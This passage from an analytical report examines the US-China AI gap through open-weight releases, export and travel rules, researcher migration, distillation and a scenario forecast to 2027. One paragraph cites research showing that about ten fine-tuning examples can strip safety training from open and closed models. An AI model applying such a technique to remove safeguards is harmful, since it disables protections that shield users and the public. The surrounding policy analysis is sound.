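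The main reason to stop publishing weights is revenue, because any cloud company can sell access to a published model without having paid to develop it. Publishers have started to protect their revenue by delaying the release of weights or by requiring a share of sales. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model, but Moonshot sold K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. Amazon released its Ergo model under a revenue-sharing licence, an increasingly common arrangement. Lambert thinks the future of open models may depend on whether such licences bring in enough money.

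A developer that publishes its weights also learns less from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Moonshot can't easily collect feedback from copies of K3 that run on other companies' servers.

### What Beijing did in 2026

China's government could stop these releases, so it has at least tolerated them. During 2026 it moved towards supervising them.

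In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic open tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be kept within China. By early July, the Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the best models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

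Later that month, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage "open source and openness". Webster disagrees with observers who thought this settled the matter, because Xi also demanded security and control in the same speech. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop publication, since the state already watches online communication closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to do so.

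On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal covers deploying models abroad but not access through a paid interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology and could not export any model trained on what the state classes as "core data".

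An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that most AI technology would remain free to export. It also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish their models and license them abroad (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the ministries were still collecting comments on the draft.

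Beijing's draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models online but would supervise the transfer of the models themselves. This is almost the reverse of the approach in Washington, which cut off the use of two American models in June and no longer has a rule on exporting weights. Supervising transfers would protect the weights and the network's design, but foreign rivals could still distil the models' answers.

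### How one release helps other developers

Any developer can study and build on a published model, so restricting one company does little to stop the others from learning. Lambert says many Chinese labs build on one another's innovations, and their ties to universities help new methods spread. He says researchers at rival companies in America swap secrets privately with friends.

China also has many companies that could produce the next strong model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of developers with competitive models and argues that China therefore has no single point of failure. The food-delivery company Meituan, for example, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there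 depends partly on price, so its ranking doesn't show that LongCat was close to the frontier.

When several developers publish open models, the age of the newest one depends little on any single company. Suppose five equally good developers each publish a model every six months, at evenly spaced times. The newest open model is then 18 days old on average. If one developer stops publishing, the average age rises to 26 days, and if four stop, it rises to three months.

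Leaders can learn from these releases too, since a closed company can adopt a method that DeepSeek has published without publishing anything in return. A method that halves the compute needed gains the follower 3.3 months, but only until the leader adopts it. Outsiders can't measure how often leaders adopt published methods, because closed companies rarely say which ones they use.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing, both the leader and the follower would progress more slowly. Suppose publications by other Chinese companies account for 0.05 units of the copying follower's own monthly progress, and Chinese publications also supply 5 percent of the leader's progress. Without them, the steady gap would be (0.95 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 5 units, or 5.3 months at the leader's slower pace. That is only slightly more than the earlier 5 months, because both developers would lose 0.05 units of monthly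 progress.

### Chinese and American open models compared

In December 2026, Raschka made a comparison that looks like a test of whether chips matter:

| Model | Score on his index | Days since a closed model reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 323 | 177 |

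Amazon can buy any chip and also has its own, while Moonshot struggles to rent enough. Yet Moonshot's model was nearly three months closer to the frontier. Access to chips therefore isn't enough to keep an open developer near the frontier.

The comparison is much weaker evidence of whether chip controls work, because it sets one of China's strongest AI developers against an American company outside the leading group. The strongest American developers keep their best models closed. Lambert and his co-host were surprised that Amazon released Ergo at all, because it had shut its main AI laboratory in July.

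Distillation could explain between a third and all of the difference if it shortens a follower's lag by one to three months. Amazon would risk a lawsuit in an American court if it broke the leading companies' contractual ban on distillation, whereas a Chinese company risks little more than losing its accounts. But nobody has shown how much either company relied on distillation.

The two models also serve different purposes. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger. Amazon sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a model that many customers can afford to run, even if the model isn't the best.

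The measurement adds more uncertainty. The frontier on Raschka's index rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by weeks. Training to the test may also have raised one model's score more than the other's.

The history of American open models suggests that company strategy matters more than access to chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024, according to Raschka. That was closer than DeepSeek R1 (130 days) or Kimi K3 (95 days). Meta's next generation disappointed, and Chinese companies took the lead in open models, even though American companies could buy chips freely throughout.

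Ergo is therefore a poor guide to where Moonshot would be without chip controls. Moonshot would probably be even closer to the frontier if it had Amazon's chips and kept its own strategy.

### Who waits when a leader withholds a model?

Commey models what happens when a leader keeps a potentially dangerous model to itself. Two groups then have to find a substitute: well-resourced adversaries, such as foreign state agencies, and scattered defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers. In the model, each group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt).

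Commey's first proposition is about how long each group has the capability while the leader withholds the model. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ, so the expected discounted time is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

This rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

The second proposition is about what immediate publication would add by a given date. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, publication adds

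q × e^(−λt),

which is its value multiplied by the chance that the group would still have been waiting. If the capability is equally useful to both, publication therefore adds more for the slower group.

With Commey's illustrative rates (0.95 for adversaries, 0.70 for defenders and a discount rate of 0.35), the results are:

| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
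| Discounted time with the capability | 2.09 years | 1.90 years |
| Chance of a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
| What publication adds after a year, if q = 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

In the model, blocking one route may achieve little because the rates of separate routes add up. Suppose a follower could obtain a substitute from open releases at a rate of 1.5 a year, by distillation at 0.3 and by theft at 0.2. Its average wait would be six months. Blocking distillation would lengthen the wait to 7.1 months, and ending open releases would lengthen it to two years.

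Open releases also weaken the claim that withholding models favours adversaries. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Adversaries and defenders can download an open model on the same day, although adversaries may have better hardware to run it. If Chinese developers stopped releasing model weights, adversaries with other routes to these capabilities would regain their advantage.

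A supporter of withholding can reply that defenders don't need a substitute, because the leader can give them supervised access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, while still denying the model to adversaries. Publishing the weights would also help unskilled attackers who couldn't have found a substitute, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards. This reply is strong if the leader chooses the right defenders and its safeguards don't block their work the way safeguards blocked Hugging Face's.

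Commey allows for these points in a fuller model, using illustrative figures rather than measured ones. With these figures, the best policy gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. Immediate publication with safeguards comes a close second, and permanent control does clearly worse. Permanent control was best in 18 percent of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested, but this share ranged from 8 to 32 percent when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions.

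The constant rate also probably understates how useful short delays are. With an average wait of six months, it implies that 39 percent of followers would have a substitute within three months, even though a developer that needs six months to train a competing model would not have one by then.

### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can make AI less safe if users have no supervised alternative. Users may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, and regulators would then see less of what those users do. Countries without the hardware to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

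Gomes adds that closed models share one of the main weaknesses of open ones. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that as few as ten training examples could undo a model's safety training, for less than 20 cents through OpenAI's paid service. The attack worked on Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes would therefore allow wide publication but build checks into the chips that run the models, so that operators could prove what their hardware was doing.

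The evidence shows that some users get round restrictions, but not that enough do so to increase the total risk. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, far fewer than the equivalent of one million H100s that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. The provider of a closed model can also detect an attack on its safety training and close the account, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

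Gomes's alternative would take years to work. Most existing chips lack the necessary checks, and China would have to agree to build them into Huawei's chips. The argument better supports offering supervised access alongside any restriction. Without that access, customers whom American companies turn away may bring Chinese developers revenue and research that help them catch up.

### How open releases respond to restrictions

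Tighter chip restrictions give Chinese developers more reason to publish their models' weights, because other companies can then serve their users. The restrictions also delay new models and make revenue more urgent. In 2026, Moonshot responded by selling its models for less than two weeks before publishing the weights. If developers become shorter of money, they will probably sell their models for one to three months before publishing, and more of their licences will require a share of revenue.

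Looser chip restrictions could make Chinese models better but less open. Alibaba and ByteDance already keep some of their models closed. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve every customer, it might also earn more by not releasing the weights of its next model.

When restrictions interrupt foreign customers' access to American models, as happened in June, those customers become more interested in weights they can keep. A credible promise of steady access would reduce that interest.

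These are rough estimates of the chance that at least two of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI will publish the weights of their best models during 2027:

| Situation | Chance |
|---|---|
| Restrictions stay as they were in December 2026 | 80% |
| The US tightens its rules on chips and rented compute | 75% |
| The US loosens those rules considerably | 65% |
| Beijing bars the publication of frontier models | 10% |

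Beijing's decision matters most because it could override the companies' own incentives. A ban would probably do little to the gap between the best Chinese and American developers, since China's best developer has less to learn from its domestic rivals than they do from it. People and companies elsewhere that rely on downloadable models would lose more. They could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, but newer models would have to come mainly from American publishers. If those publishers stayed six months behind the frontier, the best downloadable model's lag would roughly double from the three months Raschka measured.

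## Movement of researchers and know-how

A researcher who changes employers can bring knowledge that isn't in any published paper or downloaded model. Restrictions on people can backfire more directly than restrictions on chips, because a researcher turned away by one country can go to work for its rival.

### What moves with a person

Papers mostly report the methods that worked, but someone who took part in the research also remembers which ideas failed, and often why. A company that hires that person can avoid repeating the failed experiments. This saves a lot of computing power, because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments.

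Running a large training job also takes experience. Some chips break during the run. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps, and engineers have to decide whether to wait for it to recover or go back to an earlier saved copy. Experienced researchers are also better at guessing what to try next and which results from small models will hold in large ones. To keep this kind of knowledge at home, Britain once banned skilled artisans from emigrating.

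Followers can work out a lot without hiring anyone. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because it makes the effort safer for a rival. A new recruit therefore saves a follower part of those months. Even a company that learned everything on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

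### Where AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, began the longest-running count of AI researchers by origin. It covered people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the 2019 results, which came from a sample of 675 people. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

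| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Were in China, among those with a first degree from there | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The years are not perfectly comparable. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, so a few points of any change may come from differing definitions. But other counts show the same direction. The Economist also found that nearly 70 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

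Chinese-trained researchers working in China made up 39 percent of all authors in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2022. About half of that gain came from China training a larger share of the world's researchers, and the other half from keeping more of them. If the share who stayed had remained at 57 percent, the 2025 figure would have been 32 percent.

The United States is still attracting people from China. Researchers who trained in China but worked elsewhere fell from about 20 percent of the conference's authors in 2022 to 18 percent in 2025, but their number probably rose because the conference grew. For every American-trained researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China has gained researchers mainly by keeping its own graduates. It has had little success in recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and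 generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect guide to the people who build frontier models, because a researcher at OpenAI who publishes nothing isn't counted. Google employed the most authors in 2022 and Peking University did in 2025, which could mean that Chinese universities improved or that American companies published less.

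### Two studies that seem to disagree about returnees

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in the Hoover Institution study *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A publication database showed past or present employers and universities for 201 of them. More than half of those 201, 111 people, had only ever worked or studied in China. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

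Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, when DeepSeek had published seven papers by 356 authors. Among the 271 authors with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had careers only in China, almost the same share as in the original study. Seventy percent of the authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave.

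The DeepSeek data can't support that conclusion, because the sample consists of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Most of them would be in China even if nearly all Chinese students who went to America stayed there. The database may also have merged the records of different people who share a name, since it links some of DeepSeek's authors to drug companies and a children's hospital. Such errors would make the authors' careers look more international than they were.

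Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in America and tracking them over time. Exactly 100 researchers in the 2019 sample had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China, and three were elsewhere. On average, less than 2 percent of the group left for China each year.

A few returnees matter more than an average shows. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in China in 2023. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities. More recently, Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) also describes a growing number of returning AI researchers.

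The DeepSeek study is better evidence of how little China now depends on returnees. DeepSeek got close to the frontier even though most of the authors it recruited had never left the country.

### What American restrictions have done

From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged some Chinese-born scientists, but many of the cases later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. They add that several studies found a sharp rise in Chinese-born researchers of all disciplines leaving for China.

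AI researchers seem to have left much less often. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years, according to Georgetown University's CSET. The 87 percent in the later sample is only slightly lower, although that sample also included established researchers. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Access to chips is probably another, since researchers can run more large experiments in America.

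Visa rules mostly affect people who haven't arrived yet. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. Ma and Yang think more Chinese researchers stay at home partly because of such rules and partly because of China's booming job market, but nobody has measured the two effects separately. The pandemic also kept people from travelling. The share of Indian researchers working in America fell too, which suggests that rules aimed at China can't be the whole explanation.

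By September 2026, the administration's proposed fee for a new H-1B visa was $103,265, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). That is less than a third of a junior researcher's yearly pay at OpenAI, so leading developers could afford it for people they really want, but start-ups would find it harder. Similarly, a researcher at the Singaporean institute RSIS told CNA that famous researchers and founders can still cross borders, but students and mid-career engineers may find it harder (*Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race*, 2026).

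Limits on what foreign staff may work on, like those in the June 2026 order to Anthropic, would hurt American developers sooner. Half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list, and 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. Both figures appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article by Ma. Some of these people are now American citizens, so a rule based on nationality would affect fewer of them than the figures suggest.

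### What Beijing's travel limits do

Since early 2026, China's government has required leading AI researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. Officials stress that this isn't a complete ban on travel, but they plan to add more people to the list of those who need approval.

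Part of the motive was Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI start-up Manus, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. The exit rules of 15 September also cover Chinese citizens at foreign companies, according to the Japanese news agency Kyodo, but it is unclear how officials will apply them.

The travel limits make it harder for American companies to hire China's best people, but researchers who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad. The limits could also discourage people from returning, because a Chinese researcher at Google who takes a job at DeepSeek may need permission for every later trip. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious people may decide to leave China early in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on the list. If so, Beijing would lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

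### Which part of the model changes

In the simple model of catching up, these movements change the leader's pace (g), the follower's own progress (h) and the copying rate (c):

| Movement | Leader's pace | Follower's own progress | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer researchers go from China to America | Falls | Rises | Falls slightly, because fewer people can later return |
| More researchers return to China | Falls | Rises | Rises while their knowledge is fresh |
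| More researchers move between American companies | Rises | No direct change | No direct change |
| More researchers move between Chinese companies | No direct change | Rises | Rises slightly, because each returnee's knowledge reaches more companies |

A returnee's knowledge of the leader's methods goes out of date as those methods change, so the copying rate stays higher only if new people keep arriving. The returnee's skill lasts much longer. The Chinese steel plants with Soviet-trained engineers kept pulling ahead of the others for decades after the Soviet experts left.

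Border controls don't stop researchers from moving between companies in the same country. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. According to Stan, Chinese AI and chip companies have started to give engineers shares to keep them from leaving. If that works, it will slow the spread of know-how within China.

### What a saved training run is worth

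Suppose a researcher returns from an American company and warns a Chinese developer that a planned design becomes unstable in large models. The warning could spare the developer a failed training run. A realistic size for that run is DeepSeek V3's 2.79 million hours of chip time, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips.

| Assumption or result | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the run complete when it fails beyond repair | 60% |
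| Chip time lost | 1.67 million hours |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $3.3 million |
| Training time lost | 4.9 weeks |
| Time to find the fault and restart | 2 weeks |
| Total delay | 6.9 weeks, or 1.6 months |

The warning saves this much only if the run would otherwise have failed. If it lowers the chance of failure from 30 percent to 10 percent, it saves a fifth of the total on average, or 1.4 weeks and 330,000 hours of chip time.

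A failure this expensive is probably rare, because a rollback usually sets a run back only a few hours or days. DeepSeek reported that V3 needed no rollbacks, so a returning researcher's warning could not have saved it a failed run. The warning would be more useful to a newer company, or to an experienced one trying an unfamiliar method.

Knowing which experiments to skip may save more chip time. If the developer spends three hours of chip time on experiments for every hour of the final run, and the returnee's advice makes a tenth of the experiments unnecessary, the developer saves 840,000 hours, two and a half times the expected saving from avoiding the failed run.

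Saving a single run shrinks the gap only temporarily. If the copying follower gets 1.6 months closer to the leader, it has less to copy, and only about half a month of that gain is left after a year. If instead new returnees save it 1.4 weeks on each of two models every year, it makes about 5 percent more progress each month, and its steady gap falls from 5 months to 4.5.

### Does openness cost the leader more than closure?

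Supporters of restriction can cite Moonshot. Its founder trained at an American university, and his company now makes the best open-weight model in the world. Know-how from inside a leading company is even more valuable than university training, and the company can't take it back when an employee leaves.

The argument for openness is that many foreign researchers stay and work in the United States. Kaiming He wrote the most cited research paper of this century with colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and now works for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, according to KrASIA. The Hoover Institution warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could lead China to train its own researchers faster.

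The 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed allow a rough comparison. If America had never admitted them and all had done equally good work in China, America would have lost the work of 87 researchers and China would have gained it. China would have lost only what the ten returnees learned in America. Because the work of the 87 counts as both a loss for America and a gain for China, keeping all 100 out would have widened the gap only if each returnee's American know-how was worth, on average, more than the work of about 17 researchers.

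This comparison favors openness too much. American employers would have hired other people, some of the 100 would have gone to Europe, and Chinese companies might not have had enough chips for the rest. But even if these factors removed three quarters of America's loss and of China's gain, each returnee's know-how would still have to be worth more than four researchers' work. The know-how of someone who founds a company like Moonshot might be worth far more than that, but most returnees' know-how is probably worth less, and a visa officer can't tell which students will go on to found such companies.

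Driving out people who already work at a leading American company hurts the leader more than turning away students, because an employee who leaves for China takes along methods that a rejected student never learned. A company worried about leaks can limit its most sensitive results to the staff who need them, whatever their nationality.

### Direction and speed

American visa limits will probably shrink the gap, but slowly. Suppose 10 percent of the researchers at American developers are new each year, 40 percent of those come from China, and visa limits keep out a quarter of that group. The developers would then have 1 percent fewer researchers after one year and about 5 percent fewer after five. Compute accounts for most progress at the frontier, so losing 5 percent of staff might slow the leader by 2 percent. If the researchers who stayed in China added 0.02 units a month to the follower's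 own progress, the steady gap would fall from 5 months to 4.7 for the copying follower and to 4.1 for the self-reliant one. By the end of 2027, the gap would have shrunk by less than a tenth of a month.

Beijing's travel limits widen the gap instead, and could have an effect sooner. If they cut the copying rate by 2 to 5 percent, a six-month gap would eventually grow by 0.1 to 0.3 months, minus whatever China gains by keeping people whom American companies would have hired.

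Only a sudden departure of experienced staff from American companies could change the gap quickly. A permanent version of the June order might cause one, because foreign researchers who couldn't work on their employer's best models would have a strong reason to leave. If some of them joined China's leading developer and saved it seven weeks (1.6 months) on its next model, the gap would shrink by that much when the model was released.

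## A worked forecast to the end of 2027

The capability gap between the United States and China will probably average about seven months in the second half of 2027, roughly a month more than in 2026. This estimate combines three scenarios for how strictly the US government and American AI companies apply the restrictions in place since November 2026.

### Defining the quantity

This section forecasts the average gap, in months, between the best Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 1 July to 31 December 2027. The average uses the gap on each day, with models matched by date. A Chinese model counts from the day the public can use it, and an American model matches it if it scores at least as high.

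Forecasters should also agree in advance which version of the index to use, because Epoch AI revises old scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in one version and 153.7 in a version from May 2026, a difference of about six weeks of frontier progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose by a similar amount, so such revisions partly cancel out when measuring the gap. The first version published after 1 March 2028 would be a sensible choice, since Epoch should have scored most late-2027 models by then.

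Small differences in score can change the measured lag by weeks. SCSP gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 158. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached that level on 23 April 2026, 12 weeks before K3 came out. But if K3's score was rounded up from 157.6, GPT-5.4 Pro had already beaten it on 5 March, and the lag was 19 weeks.

### The starting gap

From 2023 to 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It seems to have narrowed since. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute put China's leading open models 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in 2026.

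A calculation from ECI scores gives a similar figure for 2026. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind when it came out on 20 April and 7.9 months behind when K3 replaced it in July. K3 was 2.8 months behind at release and 6.0 months behind by 23 October, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The lag averaged 5.4 months over the whole period, or less if another Chinese model outscored the latest Kimi model at any point.

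The forecast therefore starts from a gap of six months on 1 December 2026, with a plausible range of three to eight months. K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on a different index at that date, but it had come out recently, and the catch-up model requires the average gap over the whole release cycle.

### Three scenarios

In the simple model of catching up, where the leader gains one unit a month, own progress of 0.40 units and a copying rate of 10 percent would keep the gap at six months without new restrictions. The scenarios change these numbers:

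- **Tight restriction.** Washington refuses most licences for rented compute and stops most middlemen. Google and Meta block distillation as strictly as OpenAI and Anthropic do.
- **Leaky enforcement.** Chinese developers keep about half of the compute they rent abroad and find other American models to distil.
- **Trade deal.** Washington suspends the November rule before it takes full effect, and Beijing lets Chinese companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips.

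| Change | Tight restriction | Leaky enforcement | Trade deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own progress, from chips and rented compute | −0.25 units a month from March 2027 | −0.10 from March 2027 | +0.15 from June 2027 |
| Own progress, from extra effort | +0.05 from March 2027 | +0.02 from March 2027 | None |
| Copying rate | −25% from December 2026 | −10% from December 2026 | −10% from December 2026 |
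| Leader's pace | No change | No change | No change |

The compute losses start in March because existing suppliers have until mid-February to obtain licences. The forecast assumes that a trade deal would leave Chinese developers with 50% more training compute, which would add about two months of progress over a year.

Most of the cut in the copying rate comes from safeguards against distillation, and about three percentage points come from Beijing's travel limits. Under tight restriction, the cut also reflects a shortage of chips, which keeps developers from training on everything they copy. A trade deal between governments would not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to remove their safeguards, so the copying rate stays lower in that scenario too.

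The forecast needs no separate adjustment for open weights, because Chinese developers will probably keep publishing them and China's best developer gains least from the others' releases. American visa limits work too slowly to affect the gap much by the end of 2027.

### Running the model

Under leaky enforcement, the change in the gap in December 2026 is

1 − 0.40 − 0.09 × 6 = 0.06 months.

In March, when the loss of compute begins, it rises to

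1 − 0.32 − 0.09 × 6.2 = 0.12 months.

Continuing to the end of 2027 gives these gaps in months:

| | Tight restriction | Leaky enforcement | Trade deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 March 2027 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 July 2027 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 31 December 2027 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| **Average, second half of 2027** | **8.1** | **6.8** | **5.9** |
| Eventual gap if nothing else changed | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
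| **Probability** | **25%** | **55%** | **20%** |

A forecaster who used only the eventual gap would overstate the effect of tight restriction in 2027 by more than two months.

The probabilities are judgements. Leaky enforcement is the most likely scenario because the Bureau of Industry and Security will decide on licences case by case, middlemen can hide their customers, and Moonshot has already switched to distilling other American models.

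Some signs point to tighter restrictions. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026). *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Washington is also considering further limits on sales of chipmaking equipment and AI memory chips to China.

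The US government has reversed its chip policy before, so a trade deal is plausible. But Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, so a deal would have to change Nvidia's policy as well as both governments' policies.

Weighting the three averages by their probabilities gives 6.9 months. The uncertainty is much wider than the differences between the scenarios, because the starting gap may be wrong and a single strong release can change the average. A reasonable 80 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 10 months:

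| Average gap in the second half of 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 5 months | 15% |
| 5 to 7 months | 40% |
| 7 to 9 months | 30% |
| Over 9 months | 15% |

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time under leaky enforcement, where the average is 6.8 months, gives:

| Assumption | Values tried | Average gap in the second half of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in December 2026 | 3 or 8 months | 3.6 or 8.9 months |
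| Fall in own progress | None or 0.3 units a month | 6.4 or 7.9 months |
| Fall in the copying rate | None or a third | 6.4 or 7.9 months |
| Leader's pace from January 2027 | 20% slower or 50% faster | 6.9 or 6.6 months |
| Copying rate before the restrictions, with the same six-month gap | 0.10 or 0.02 | 6.8 or 6.6 months |

The starting gap affects the forecast most by far, so measuring today's gap better would improve the estimate more than studying the new rules. The estimated effect of the restrictions depends much less on the starting gap. Leaky enforcement adds 0.6 months if the gap starts at three months and 0.9 months if it starts at eight.

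The follower's reliance on copying has little effect on the gap by the end of 2027 but a large effect later. If the copying rate before the restrictions were 0.02, leaky enforcement would eventually widen the gap to 11 months instead of 7.6.

The leader's pace matters little for the gap in months but a lot for the difference in ability. If American developers progressed 50 percent faster from January 2027 and Chinese developers' own progress didn't speed up, the average difference would be nearly ten units instead of 6.8. Such a speedup could happen if AI accelerates AI research. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI points out that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent was doubling every month. He does not consider this strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration within six months.

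The forecast also assumes that the gap would have stayed at six months without the restrictions. If China's own progress would instead have narrowed it towards five, the average gap in late 2027 would be 5.4 months without restrictions and 6.1 months with leaky enforcement. Critics would probably say the restrictions had done nothing, because the gap would look almost unchanged from 2026, even though it would be about three weeks wider than it would have been without them.

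### Published forecasts

In the best-known forecast, DeepSeek researchers put the gap at about three to six months and estimated that it could widen to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely. The forecast comes from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October 2026, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

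In both this forecast and the model, the gap could eventually reach nine months, but the timing differs. Ending distillation would probably reduce the copying rate by a third at most. In this forecast, a reduction that large would eventually widen a six-month gap to nine months, but the gap would average only 7.4 months in the second half of 2027. If the gap was three months in October, widening it to nine would require cutting the copying rate by two-thirds, and few estimates of distillation's contribution are that high.

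The nine-month figure also depends on distillation ending completely, which is unlikely. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models reportedly put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts, but followers can still distill other companies' models.

Other forecasts point the opposite way. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Its analyst Robert Lea concluded that the narrowing gap cast further doubt on whether America's dominance could last.

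If that trend continued in a straight line, China would catch up around the end of 2026. But the figures come from LiveBench, a test with a maximum score, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Scores on such a test can converge while one developer remains months behind. Bloomberg's analysis also predates the rule on rented compute.

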